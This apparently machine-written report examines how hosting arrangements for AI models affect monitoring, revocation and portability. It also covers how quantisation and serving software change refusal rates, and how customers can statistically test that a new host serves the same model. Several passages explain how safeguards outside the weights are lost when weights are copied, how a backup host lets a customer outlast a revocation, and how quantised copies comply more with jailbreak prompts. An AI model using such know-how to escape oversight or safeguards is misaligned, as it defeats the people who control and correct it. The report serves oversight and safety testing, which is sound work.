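# Does it matter for safety where an AI model runs? Moving, monitoring and withdrawing deployed models

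## Where models run and who controls each part

A trained AI model is a set of files containing the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it. Running a trained model is called inference, and for large models it requires accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. The developer, the organisation that trained the model and first decided how to release it, need not own or operate these chips. The host, whoever operates the machines that run the model, may be the developer, a cloud company, the customer, or someone unconnected to the developer who has downloaded the files.

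The difference matters for safety because only some of a model's protections are in its files. The rest are part of the host's service and don't move with the files. The Thoughtworks article *Model sovereignty is not about owning the model* reduces control to who runs the computation and who can observe, halt or alter it. Different companies can hold those powers, which is easiest to see by following a single request.

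### The path of a request

Customers can send requests to Claude Fable 5, a model that the developer Anthropic released in June 2026, through Amazon Bedrock. Bedrock is the managed model service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The customer's program signs each request with its AWS credentials, and the account system checks who is asking, whether that identity may use the model and whether the account is within its quota. According to AWS, the host must store Fable 5 traffic for a time for misuse review, so Bedrock blocks the request and returns an error if the customer has set its account to store nothing.

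The prompt then goes to a safety classifier, a separate system that checks requests or outputs and can block them. Fable 5's classifiers check for dual-use content in cybersecurity and biology. According to AWS's documentation page for the model, *Claude Fable 5*, the customer pays nothing if the block comes before inference begins, but pays for any text already generated if it comes later. Either way, the program receives an ordinary success code, with "refusal" given as the stop reason in a separate field, so customer software that only checks for error codes will miss the refusal.

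A prompt that passes goes to the serving software, which queues requests, loads the weights into the accelerators' memory, runs the calculation and sends the answer back piece by piece. The accelerators may be in a different region from the one where the request enters. Under Bedrock's US routing, a request that enters in Northern Virginia may run there, in Ohio or in Oregon. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps any stored prompts and answers in the region where the request ran. Returning the answer also creates a billing record and, for this model, a log entry.

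Of these parts, only the weights are strictly the model. They contain what it has learned, including its trained habit of declining certain requests. The account system, classifiers, serving software, logs and hardware are all separate from it. For example, AWS (2026) described Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 as "the same model without those safety classifiers" as another Anthropic product. Anthropic considers the two products different enough to limit Mythos 5 to a small group of customers while selling the version with classifiers generally.

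The surrounding service also determines what happens after a classifier fires. AWS wrote in its June 2026 launch post that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer harmful prompts to Fable 5, at the older model's price. The later documentation page describes a refusal message instead. A customer who tested Fable 5 in June was therefore testing the service's routing rule as well as the model's weights.

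A developer can try to keep the safeguards outside the weights in place when a model runs on another company's platform. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a policy page for its most capable models, says that its rules "follow the model" onto Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, and that real-time classifiers apply to all traffic, even traffic that nobody stores. But this promise covers only hosts that have agreed to it. Nothing in the model's files enforces it, so a thief who copied the weights would get the trained refusals but none of the other safeguards.

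### Five hosting arrangements

The simplest arrangement is the developer's own service, where the developer runs the serving software and keeps the logs, even if another company owns the building. *Claude Platform on AWS* describes a current example in which AWS handles login and billing while Anthropic operates the service, sets the rate limits and processes the prompts. Workspaces created since 18 September 2026 run on AWS infrastructure. For these workspaces, AWS is a compute provider, meaning it rents out computing hardware, and Anthropic still controls the model.

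A model offered through a third-party cloud can look almost the same to the customer. One example is Claude in Amazon Bedrock, which AWS sells alongside the service just described but runs entirely itself. AWS's *Data protection* explains that the Bedrock team owns one deployment account per model developer in each region. The developer delivers its model, and AWS copies the developer's inference software into that account. The developer cannot enter the account, so it sees neither logs nor prompts. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* confirms that Anthropic staff have no access to the inference infrastructure. Terms can override this default. At launch, AWS required Fable 5 customers to let it share their traffic with Anthropic, but AWS now reviews the traffic itself.

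Capacity dedicated to one customer can be weak or strong. The weak form is a reserved share of a shared cloud, such as Bedrock's "Reserved" tier (not offered for Fable 5), which secures throughput but doesn't change who controls anything else. The strong form is a set of machines that serves nobody else, and AWS AI Factories are the current example. According to Computertrends' *AWS nasadí modely Claude přímo v datacentrech zákazníků*, AWS installs and runs its equipment inside the customer's data centre, and the capacity serves only that customer or communities it chooses, such as government agencies. Accounts differ on who provides the hardware. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, writes that the customer does. EconoTimes' *AWS and Anthropic Offer On-Site Claude to Enterprise Customers* (2026) reports that the customer supplies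 space and electricity and AWS supplies the rest. Computertrends reports the same, and this version is more likely right.

An AI Factory sits in a room the customer owns, but AWS manages it, so its location can mislead people about who controls it. Prompts, answers and automated safety checks stay on site, while AWS updates the software through one of its outside regions. These details come from HeadTopics' *AWSがAnthropicやOpenAIのAIモデルをオンプレミスで提供開始*, which relays a Japanese news report on a diagram Anthropic published.

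That remote control is lost when a model runs on the customer's own machines or on disconnected ones. Google sells its Gemini models on Google Distributed Cloud, which comes in an air-gapped version, with no connection to outside networks, and a connected version on hardware that Google manages (Google Cloud, *Google Distributed Cloud*). Only the air-gapped version belongs in this category, because control of the connected version resembles that of an AI Factory. Shirodkar, who manages the product at Google, explains in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on premises* that customers can buy the Nvidia systems for it through Google or other sellers. Customers can also use the specialist cloud company Cirrascale, which has offered Gemini from its own data centres since April 2026, either connected or fully air-gapped, according to TechIntelPro's *Cirrascale Brings Gemini On-Premises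 via Google Distributed Cloud* (2026).

The last arrangement is downloading an open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone may download and run. Bedrock also hosts this model, so the same model can run under more than one arrangement, and any screening AWS applies to its own copy does not affect downloaded copies. The hardware needed to run small models is shrinking. In late November 2026, PYMNTS's *Small AI Models Give Banks a Way to Keep Sensitive Data In-House* reported that three companies had each just shipped a model small enough for a laptop or a single chip. Running one's own model also takes work, which Thoughtworks says includes sending new weights to many machines, keeping versions consistent and evaluating models that run offline.

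### Who can run, see, change and stop the model

The table shows who holds each of four powers in the five arrangements. The entries for the two cloud services are based mostly on the companies' documents. Those for disconnected machines and open weights follow from physical possession, since the customer is normally also the host. Customers can always record their own requests, so the column on use mainly shows what anyone else can see.

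| Hosting arrangement | Keep it running | See its use | Change it | Stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer, while its compute provider supplies machines | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Model offered through a third-party cloud | Host | Host; developer only where terms allow | Developer supplies versions, host installs them | Host; developer through its contract with the host |
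| Capacity dedicated to one customer (AI Factories) | Host, with the customer's space and power | Customer; host only through automated checks | Host, with versions from the developer | Host remotely; customer by cutting the power |
| Customer's own or disconnected machines | Customer | Customer | Customer, with versions from the developer | Customer; developer at most through an expiring licence |
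| Downloaded open weights | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer, for its own copy only |

On a third-party cloud, the host decides how long a model version stays available. According to Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Opus 4.6 and earlier)*, partners set their own retirement dates, which can differ from Anthropic's. AWS says it will not retire Fable 5 before 9 June 2027. The host can also cut off customers. AWS may suspend a customer that breaks the terms or fails to answer its questions. It sends those questions to the email address on the account, so a company that doesn't check that mailbox could lose access to its model.

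The rest of this report uses five terms for the goals behind these powers. Availability is whether the people who depend on a model can use it when they need it. Monitoring is observing how a model is used and what it does, during a request or afterwards. Controllability is the power to change, restrict or stop a model that is already in use. Revocation, one use of that power, is withdrawing existing access from a customer, a region or everyone, as in the June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models. Portability is how easily a model, or a service built on it, can be moved to other hardware or another host. It has no column in the table because it concerns movement between the rows.

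These goals can conflict, because a backup connection that protects an honest customer from an outage also protects a dishonest one from being cut off. Suppose a bank runs its assistant on Claude Platform on AWS and keeps a second connection to Bedrock. Anthropic's documentation says that the two draw on separate pools of capacity and that customers can switch from one to the other when one fails, though it doesn't recommend this specific setup. The bank has to prepare for the switch, since keys, workspaces and settings do not carry over even between Anthropic's own services. After that, an outage on one service causes little disruption. But if Anthropic closes the bank's account for misuse, the bank can make the same switch to Bedrock, where AWS controls the account. Until AWS also acts, the revocation is only a short interruption.

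### Structured access

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) makes the standard case for keeping weights out of customers' hands. The title is his name for an arrangement in which the developer lets people use a model through a controlled interface but doesn't give them the means to rebuild it. He starts from the idea that weights are both information and a tool. As information, they are hard to share partially, because the recipient knows either too little to run the model or enough to do anything with it. Microsoft researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose outputs they thought were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code, which produces the text. Users either got no text or found replacement code online and had the full chatbot.

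A developer who shares information also cannot take it back or stop the recipient from passing it on. A developer who gives access to a tool can limit what the recipient uses and cancel the access later, as with a keycard.

Shevlane divides the necessary controls into two groups. Use controls govern who may use the model, for what and how much. Some are in the software, such as output filters, and others are procedures, such as vetting customers. Modification and reproduction controls prevent users from escaping the use controls by altering or copying the model. Use controls depend on this second group, because someone who holds the weights can retrain the model until a built-in safeguard disappears. A cloud service provides much of the second group with little extra effort, since the user has no file to alter. A user can still train a new model on the old one's answers, and request quotas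 only slow this down.

Local copies can have controls too. Shevlane lists licence keys that expire, weights that work only with a secret key, and models so sensitive to small changes that further training ruins them. He calls this effort "an uphill struggle" and notes that the developer of a local copy cannot directly see how it is used. Some applications still need a local copy, such as self-driving cars, which cannot rely on a network connection.

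One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in companies with a commercial interest in who gets access. Shevlane answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. He adds that open release spreads less power than it seems to. Each person who downloads a model can use it freely but has no say over how others use it, and many technologies mostly strengthen those who already have authority and money. For example, making handcuffs widely available does not give more people the power to arrest.

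That is a fair reply to the claim that downloads democratise AI, but it does less for a customer worried about depending on the developer. A hospital with the weights on its own disks can keep using the model during a dispute with the developer. If the hospital instead relies on access that the developer can cancel, outside regulation of access might make a cancellation fairer, but the hospital would still need another model immediately.

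### From the cloud to the customer's building

When Shevlane wrote, the practical choice was between a cloud interface and a downloaded file. By 2026, frontier models, the most capable of their time, were routinely available through several cloud routes. AWS offered Fable 5 through both Bedrock and Claude Platform on 9 June, the day the model launched. In November 2026, Anthropic listed the model's successor, Fable 5.2, as available on Anthropic's own services and three outside clouds.

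On-premises offers came later. Organisations that had to keep their data in-house had mainly relied on open-source models, according to Techzine's *Google brings Gemini to on-premises data centers with Distributed Cloud*. Google made the air-gapped version of Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud generally available on 27 August 2025 and the connected version available in preview, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). AWS launched AI Factories, which include Bedrock, on 2 December 2025 (AWS, 2025). Claude became available there a year later, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026), and Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) also lists OpenAI's models.

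On-premises use is still not common. Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026) names three interested organisations: a Turkish bank, a Brazilian legal technology company and the oil company Petrobras, which said only that it was exploring the idea. But the offers make Shevlane's distinction less clear, because he defined the cloud case by hardware outside the user's possession, and an AI Factory stands in the user's own building.

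Amazon says that its Nitro v7 hardware gives Amazon's operators no access to the chips. Infobae, citing TechCrunch, reports that this was one reason Anthropic agreed to let Claude run outside its usual environment. The stated promise is to protect the customer's data from AWS and Anthropic. Anthropic also needs to protect its model weights from a customer who has physical access to the machines. For that, it depends on the hardware's defences and on attestation, a signed report of what software a machine has loaded.

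## Checking that a model behaves the same after a move

After moving a model to another host, a customer will usually check that the new service responds and is fast enough. Neither check shows whether the model still refuses the same requests, calls the right tools and answers as accurately as before. These behaviors can change even when the weights are identical. The bank in the earlier example, which keeps Bedrock as a backup for Claude Platform on AWS, needs to find such changes before an outage forces it to switch.

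Many differences between hosts are harmless. A model may word the same answer differently on two hosts, or refuse a few requests on one that it answers on the other. A move becomes a safety problem when it changes how often, overall, the model refuses harmful requests, refuses harmless ones, calls tools correctly or gets the answer right.

### Why identical weights give different answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software picks one. That token becomes part of the input for the next step, so one different choice can change the rest of the answer.

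The probabilities vary slightly because computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 plus 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. An accelerator adds thousands of numbers for each token, in an order that depends on the chip, its kernels (the small programs that each perform one operation) and how many requests the host processes together in a batch. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) cites earlier work in which batch size, numerical precision and hardware all altered the generated text. The rounding usually matters only when two tokens are almost equally likely.

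A host can also save memory by storing the weights less precisely, which is called quantisation. In a 4-bit copy, each weight takes one of sixteen values. Strictly, these are no longer the same weights, although the host may sell the model under the same name. Some methods also round the intermediate results, which makes the model's answers depend more on which requests are processed in the same batch. Abbas and colleagues tested LLM.int8(), a common 8-bit method, on six small models. Changing which requests shared a batch altered 57% to 119% as many answers as quantisation itself did.

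A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parts, the "experts", for each token. Hosts can also save computation by using fewer experts per token than the original model does, and *SafeStart* (2026) examines how much this reduces safety.

The compiler, which translates the model's code into instructions for a particular chip, may change the precision of some steps. The sampling code then picks each token according to settings such as temperature, which controls how often it picks unlikely ones. *Q-resafe* (2025) gives an example of a model that refused a request at a temperature of 0.9 but gave a harmful answer at 0.7. A single example could be chance, but it shows why both hosts must use the same settings in a comparison.

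Before the model runs, the prompt template turns the conversation into the single text that the model reads, with markers showing where each speaker starts. If the marker that opens the assistant's turn is missing, the model may continue the user's text instead of replying.

Finally, the new host may lack safeguards that run separately from the model's weights. If it runs Fable 5 without the classifiers, comparing answers to ordinary questions will show no difference.

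*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) measured how much variation to expect when nothing important has changed. It compared three small chat models with 8-bit copies that predicted ordinary text almost exactly as the originals did. Each harmful request came with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, which puts many answers close to the boundary between complying and refusing. Only 8%, 35% and 7% of the copies' replies matched the originals token for token. An automated judge's verdicts on the original and the copy differed for 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of the prompts, but in both directions, so no model's overall rate shifted significantly. A single prompt that is refused on the old host and answered on the new one is therefore not evidence that the move changed the model's safety.

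### Anthropic's three serving faults in 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on GPUs, TPUs and Trainium chips and aims for the same quality on all of them. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) explains how three faults in the company's serving systems made Claude's answers worse in August and September of that year.

One fault, which began on 5 August, routed some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change on 29 August raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. The routing also tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same server, so some people got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing. The share peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

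In another fault, a wrong setting on TPU servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not fit the context. Some users who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters.

The remaining fault involved the TPU compiler and took longest to explain. Claude's code calculated token probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits. As a result, steps that should have identified the same token as most likely sometimes identified different ones, and the code excluded the most likely token. Anthropic had worked around a case of this in December 2024. In late August 2025 it rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second bug. That bug was in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model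 configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Neither TPU fault affected the third-party clouds, so a customer who moved from Anthropic's own service to Bedrock that August would have avoided both. But if the customer had collected reference answers from Anthropic's service in the week of the move, some might have been faulty, and the customer might then have blamed Bedrock for the difference. Reference answers should therefore be collected over several days, even when they come from the developer's own service.

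Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and initial trials with a small group of users missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. On Bedrock, where Anthropic cannot see prompts or logs by default, it would depend even more on the host and on customers' reports. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its production systems. Its account covers answer quality but gives no figures for refusals.

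### Kimi models on other companies' servers

Open-weight models are easier to compare because many companies host the same files. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, released a public test for this purpose because Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across hosts and customers had no easy way to check (*K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, 2025). The test sends Moonshot's own set of prompts to the other host and compares the results with the record from Moonshot's service, looking at when the model calls a tool and what the call contains (EvalScope, *K2-Vendor-Verifier*).

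vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's experience running Moonshot's Kimi K2 model on vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. On 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service made 1,286 tool calls, all in the correct format, while the first run on vLLM produced only 218 valid calls.

The main cause was the prompt template. As a security measure, vLLM passed on only the options that the template's code explicitly declared, which dropped the option that adds the marker for the assistant's turn. It also converted empty messages into a different data format, which the template printed into the prompt as stray code. Its software for reading tool calls rejected some usable calls because their identifiers had the wrong form. Moonshot's service avoids this by renaming the identifiers in earlier messages before the model reads them.

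After the fixes, 1,007 of vLLM's 1,325 attempted tool calls were valid. In some of the remaining failures, the model called tools that the current request did not offer, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service has an "Enforcer" that restricts the model's output to the tools on offer, and vLLM had no equivalent at the time. This difference affects safety as well as quality. Suppose a customer withdraws a tool halfway through a task, and the customer's software runs every call it receives. On a host without the Enforcer, the agent could still use that tool.

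Moonshot later widened the test. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says that differences between hosts were widespread, and that misuse of sampling settings explained many of the odd scores users had reported. The new suite's six parts cover settings, image input, long mathematical answers, tool calls and coding. It includes long answers because short tests can miss the effects of quantisation. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot sells access to its own models, so it gains when other hosts look unreliable, but vLLM's results independently show that the problem was real. None of the six parts measures refusals, so a host could match every reference score and still answer harmful requests more often.

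Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap* describes the problem from a hosting company's side. Moonshot fixes the temperature for Kimi K2.5 and rejects requests that change it, while Fireworks uses the same value as a default that customers can override. Fireworks also found that some customers' software sent an empty field for earlier reasoning, which the template turned into the word "none" in the prompt. On launch day, its gateway answered some overloaded requests with a success code and an empty body, so customers' programs did not retry them. Fireworks reports from its own measurements that it matched Moonshot's service on the verifier's tests.

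### Quantisation and refusals

A quantised model can keep its quality but become less safe, though companies often check its quality and assume that its safety has survived too. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine of them, quality stayed within 2 percentage points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 12 points. One more combination nearly met the same criteria. Seven of the nine were among the eleven combinations that used AWQ or GPTQ, two common methods for making 4-bit copies.

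Kaya's results were more mixed. The study tested each model on 400 jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get around a model's refusals. The original Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of them and its 4-bit copy with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it wasn't better at telling the two apart. Qwen2.5 3B changed in the opposite direction, but only in the test that supplied the start of a compliant reply. By the automated judge's count, its harmful continuations rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. Based on human labels, the rise was 19.4 points, with a wide interval of 6 to 33. A third model, Qwen3 4B, showed no significant change in either test.

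Kaya also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have had these effects. Random changes to the weights, as large as the rounding errors, moved the results in both directions and averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real rounding errors reversed the effect. The change in refusals therefore depends on exactly how a method rounds a particular model, so the number of bits is a poor guide. The same models give very different results under different 4-bit methods:

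| Model | 4-bit method | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | NF4 | Abbas and colleagues | Refusals down 0.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | Kadadekar | Refusals down 61.8 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | Kadadekar | Refusals down 68.2 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | Kadadekar | Refusals down 22.7 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Default of the mlx-lm software | Kaya | Compliance with jailbreaks down 10.3 points |
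| Llama 3.2 3B | Q4_K_M | Kaya | No shift |

The studies used different prompts and judges, so the rows are not strictly comparable. But both studies that tested Q4_K_M, a format for the program llama.cpp, found that it changes refusals little. Kadadekar found no change above 3 points in any of six models, but still rejected one of the six copies.

Part of any measured change may come from the measuring tool. Abbas and colleagues had two people label 100 answers and compared their labels with the results of a program that looks for typical refusal phrases. The program found only a third of the refusals of harmful requests. It missed refusals from one family of models because those models wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe, and it missed refusals that began after a long preamble. The researchers had deliberately included such cases, but even without them the program found just 60%. After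 correcting for these kinds of errors, they estimated that 4-bit quantisation raised harmful compliance by 2.6 points on average across eight models. They had earlier measured a 4.7-point fall in refusals with a corrected version of the program.

Kadadekar used only AI judges, so the exact sizes of those drops are uncertain. But a second AI judge confirmed all ten cases, and an error of the kind Abbas and colleagues describe is unlikely to explain a fall of 60 points. The three studies show that a good quality score is not enough to accept a quantised copy. They all used small models that people run on laptops and phones, so they don't show how large the effect is for the much bigger models in cloud services.

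### Testing whether two hosts serve the same model

A customer often doesn't know what has changed, or whether anything has. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a standard statistical problem: given one set of answers from a trusted reference and another from a host, could both have come from the same source? Their test needs only the answers, so it works on closed models too. It has four steps:

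1. Choose a set of prompts and collect the same number of answers from the reference and the new host, with the same settings. The paper's basic version uses 25 prompts and ten answers to each.
2. Give every pair of answers to the same prompt a similarity score. The simplest good score is the number of positions at which both answers have the same token.
3. Calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is the average similarity within the reference answers, plus the average within the new host's answers, minus twice the average between the two groups.
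4. Mix all the answers together, deal them at random into two groups of the original size and calculate the MMD again. Repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. The results form the permutation distribution, which shows how large the MMD gets by chance when the host makes no difference.

For *N* answers from each side, with *P* for the reference, *Q* for the new host and *k* for the similarity score (zero when the prompts differ), the calculation in the third step is

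$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\left[\sum_{z\neq z'\in P}k(z,z')+\sum_{z\neq z'\in Q}k(z,z')\right]-\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{z\in P}\sum_{z'\in Q}k(z,z')$$

Suppose that, for one prompt, two reference answers share 12 tokens on average, two answers from the new host share 14, and a reference answer and a new-host answer share 11. The MMD is 12 + 14 − 22 = 4. If only 8 of 1,000 random divisions give 4 or more, the p-value is 0.008, and the customer can conclude that the hosts differ, but not why.

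In simulations with quantised and watermarked models, this test detected the change in a median of 77.4% of attempts. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Even after allowing for two normal levels of precision, they found that 11 differed from Meta's published weights, including three of Amazon Bedrock's four and all four of Perplexity's. One of Perplexity's services differed from the real Llama model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The most expensive audit cost $0.93. All of the services from Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed, and the paper discloses that connection.

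A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure, because the test's power (its chance of detecting a real change) varies greatly between models. With 250 answers per side, the test always detected an 8-bit copy of Llama 3 70B, but it detected an 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B only 8% of the time, barely above its 5% false-alarm rate. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) also found power below 20% for quantised versions of smaller models. It found large differences between instances of the same model even at a reputable host, so different serving software can cause false alarms.

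The similarity score can miss differences between models too, because it compares answers one position at a time. For example, one model might answer "yes yes" half the time and "no no" the other half, while another answers "yes no" and "no yes" equally often. Both have the same mix of words in each position, so the test cannot distinguish them however many answers it collects.

A pass also applies only to the prompts tested. In most of the paper's tests, models continued Wikipedia paragraphs, which is weak evidence about refusals. In Kaya's study, an error half the size of the real rounding error left Llama's predictions on harmless text almost unchanged, but the model's rate of complying with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 points. And if a host sends only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model, most of the answers an auditor collects will still come from the promised model.

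Newer audits address some of these weaknesses. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method by Zhu and colleagues that takes one answer per prompt from the host and about 100 from a local copy of the model, then checks where the host's answer ranks among the local model's probabilities. It needs those probabilities, so a customer can use it for open-weight models but not for Claude. *API-TAIL* (2026) is designed to allow for the many legitimate ways of serving one model. It stayed within its false-alarm limit on all 26 ordinary honest services tested, and it needed a few hundred queries to detect a host that swapped the model on 10% of requests. It also needs some local computation. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge and found that 7 of 28 services on six reseller platforms were inconsistent with the official model. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD test to agents' choices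 of tools, which are closer to what their users care about than wording is.

The newer methods can still confuse a change of settings with a change of model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that its audit flagged 78% of real substitutions and 8% of small temperature changes, but also 61% of cases in which the same model had switched between minimal and high reasoning effort. A customer should therefore rule out different settings before accusing a host of substitution. Remote attestation is meant to prove which files a machine has loaded, which no set of answers can do.

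### How many prompts a safety test needs

Harmful answers from a well-trained model are rare, so a test needs many prompts to detect a change in their number. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer to 1% of harmful requests on the old host, and the customer wants to know if the new host raises this to 3%. The usual standards are a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power. The number of prompts per host is then approximately

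$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.01\times0.99+0.03\times0.97)}{(0.03-0.01)^2}\approx 765$$

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for the 5% level and 80% power. A slightly more exact formula gives 768, so about 770 prompts per host is a sensible target. With that many, the customer would expect about 8 harmful answers from the old host and 23 from the new one. AdvBench, the set of harmful requests used by Kadadekar and by Abbas and colleagues, has only 520 prompts, which is too few on its own. Repeating the same prompts is a poor substitute for adding new ones, because the repeated answers resemble each other.

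Smaller changes take far larger tests to detect. Telling a 1% compliance rate from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 prompts per host, while detecting a fall from 45% to 35%, similar to the one Kaya found with jailbreak prompts, takes only about 370. Difficult prompts are useful because a model that complies with nearly half of them has more room to change visibly in either direction.

Errors by the judge also raise the number of prompts needed. If an automated judge finds 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, the test needs about 1,600 prompts per host instead of 770. Having people read every answer would be slow, so Kaya's design sends the same prompts to both versions and has a person label only the pairs of answers on which the judge's verdicts differ, plus a random sample of the other pairs.

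Using the same prompts on both hosts also makes it possible to use McNemar's test, which is more suitable and uses only the prompts whose result changed. In Kaya's jailbreak test, 54 prompts went from compliance to refusal and 13 went the other way. If the host made no difference, these 67 changes should have split roughly evenly, and a split this uneven would almost never happen by chance.

A test that is too small will rarely find a difference between two hosts, so finding none doesn't show that they are the same. A customer who wants evidence that they are should choose the largest acceptable difference in advance and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. *SafeStart* uses a margin of 3 percentage points in either direction, and Kaya uses 5. Both are too loose for a rate of harmful answers that starts at 1%, because they would allow it to triple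 to 3%. Showing that two hosts with a true rate of 1% differ by less than 1 percentage point takes about 1,700 prompts on each host.

The test must also include harmless requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation, across 21 models, between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones. The model Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones, so a model that refuses more often on a new host is not necessarily safer.

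### An acceptance procedure

Before the move, the customer should record the model version, number format, serving software, prompt template, sampling settings and safeguards on the current host. A cloud company may not disclose all of these, so the customer should ask before signing. The customer should then collect reference answers from the current host for its own everyday tasks, at least 770 harmful requests, a similar number of harmless requests that resemble them, and tool-using conversations with several turns. Fireworks says most tool failures appear only after several rounds. Sending part of the set to the current host twice, on different days, shows how much its answers vary without any move.

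The customer should set the pass marks before seeing any results from the new host, and save the full answers, since the old version may no longer be available when a dispute arises. It should also warn both hosts about the test, because several hundred harmful requests from one account look like misuse and could lead to a suspension.

After the move, the customer should start with the checks that take the least work. If it can see the final prompt, it should compare the prompt's tokens with the developer's version, since a template fault would spoil every later test. It should also confirm the sampling settings, check that overload produces a proper error, and send some requests that the classifiers should block. For Fable 5 on Bedrock, the test program must read the stop reason to detect a block. The customer should then run the model equality test, followed by the full comparison of refusals,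 tool calls and accuracy.

These tests should take the same route as real customers' requests and run under both light and heavy load, because Anthropic's compiler fault appeared only at some batch sizes. A failed equality test is a reason to investigate, but the move can still go ahead if all the important rates stay within their margins. A clear rise in compliance with harmful requests should stop the move, even if quality has improved.

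After each software update, the customer should repeat the quick checks and the equality test, and run the full safety set if the weights, number format, template or classifiers have changed. Hosts do not always announce updates, so the customer also needs to test on a schedule. A daily test at the 5% significance level would give about 18 false alarms a year, so it is more practical to use a stricter level, such as 1%, and confirm any alarm with a second run.

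How well this works depends on who controls the updates. On the developer's own service or a third-party cloud, the customer can test only what the host currently offers, and may find a fault after its users do. The same is true of an AI Factory, where AWS installs updates remotely, unless the contract provides for advance notice or a trial copy. A customer that runs a disconnected machine or downloaded weights can test an update on a spare machine while the old version stays in service, and can switch back if the new one fails. But it has to do all the testing itself, including for faults that a cloud host's engineers might have caught.

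## Setting usage conditions that can be enforced

A model can pass every acceptance test and still be used in ways its developer forbids, because the tests measure the model's answers and not what the customer does with them. Contracts, policies and licences set rules on use, but these rules have no effect on a determined customer until somebody notices a breach and has the right and the means to act on it.

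### How a rule passes from developer to user

Up to four kinds of document can apply to a deployment. The developer's usage policy lists prohibited uses of the model. The cloud company's terms cover everything on its platform, not just AI. A reseller, or a business that builds a product on the model, has its own contract with its customers. Downloaded weights come with a licence, which is usually the only agreement between the developer and the person who downloads them.

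A contract generally binds only the parties to it. Suppose a software company uses Claude on a third-party cloud to offer an assistant to hospitals, and Anthropic forbids using the model to refuse treatment without a doctor's review. Anthropic has no contract with the hospitals, so its rule binds them only if each company repeats it in its contract with the next, using a flow-down clause. The cloud company promises Anthropic to impose the rule on its customers. The software company accepts the rule and promises to impose it on the hospitals, and each hospital promises that its staff will follow it. If the software company omits the clause, the rule doesn't bind the hospitals, although the software company has still breached its contract with the cloud company.

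Evidence of how the model is used is harder to pass along the chain. The hospital knows why it used the model, the software company has its own product's logs, and the cloud company can see requests if it stores them. Anthropic wrote the rule but may not have access to any of this information.

| Layer | Who can detect a breach | Who may act | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's usage policy | Developer on its own service; otherwise mainly the host | Developer against its own customers; elsewhere through the host | Prompts and answers, or a pattern of classifier alerts |
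| Cloud company's terms | Host, from account records and any stored traffic | Host, by suspending the service | Records the host may inspect, often with outside information about the purpose |
| Reseller's or customer's contract | The business that runs the product | That business, by closing the user's account | Product logs and complaints |
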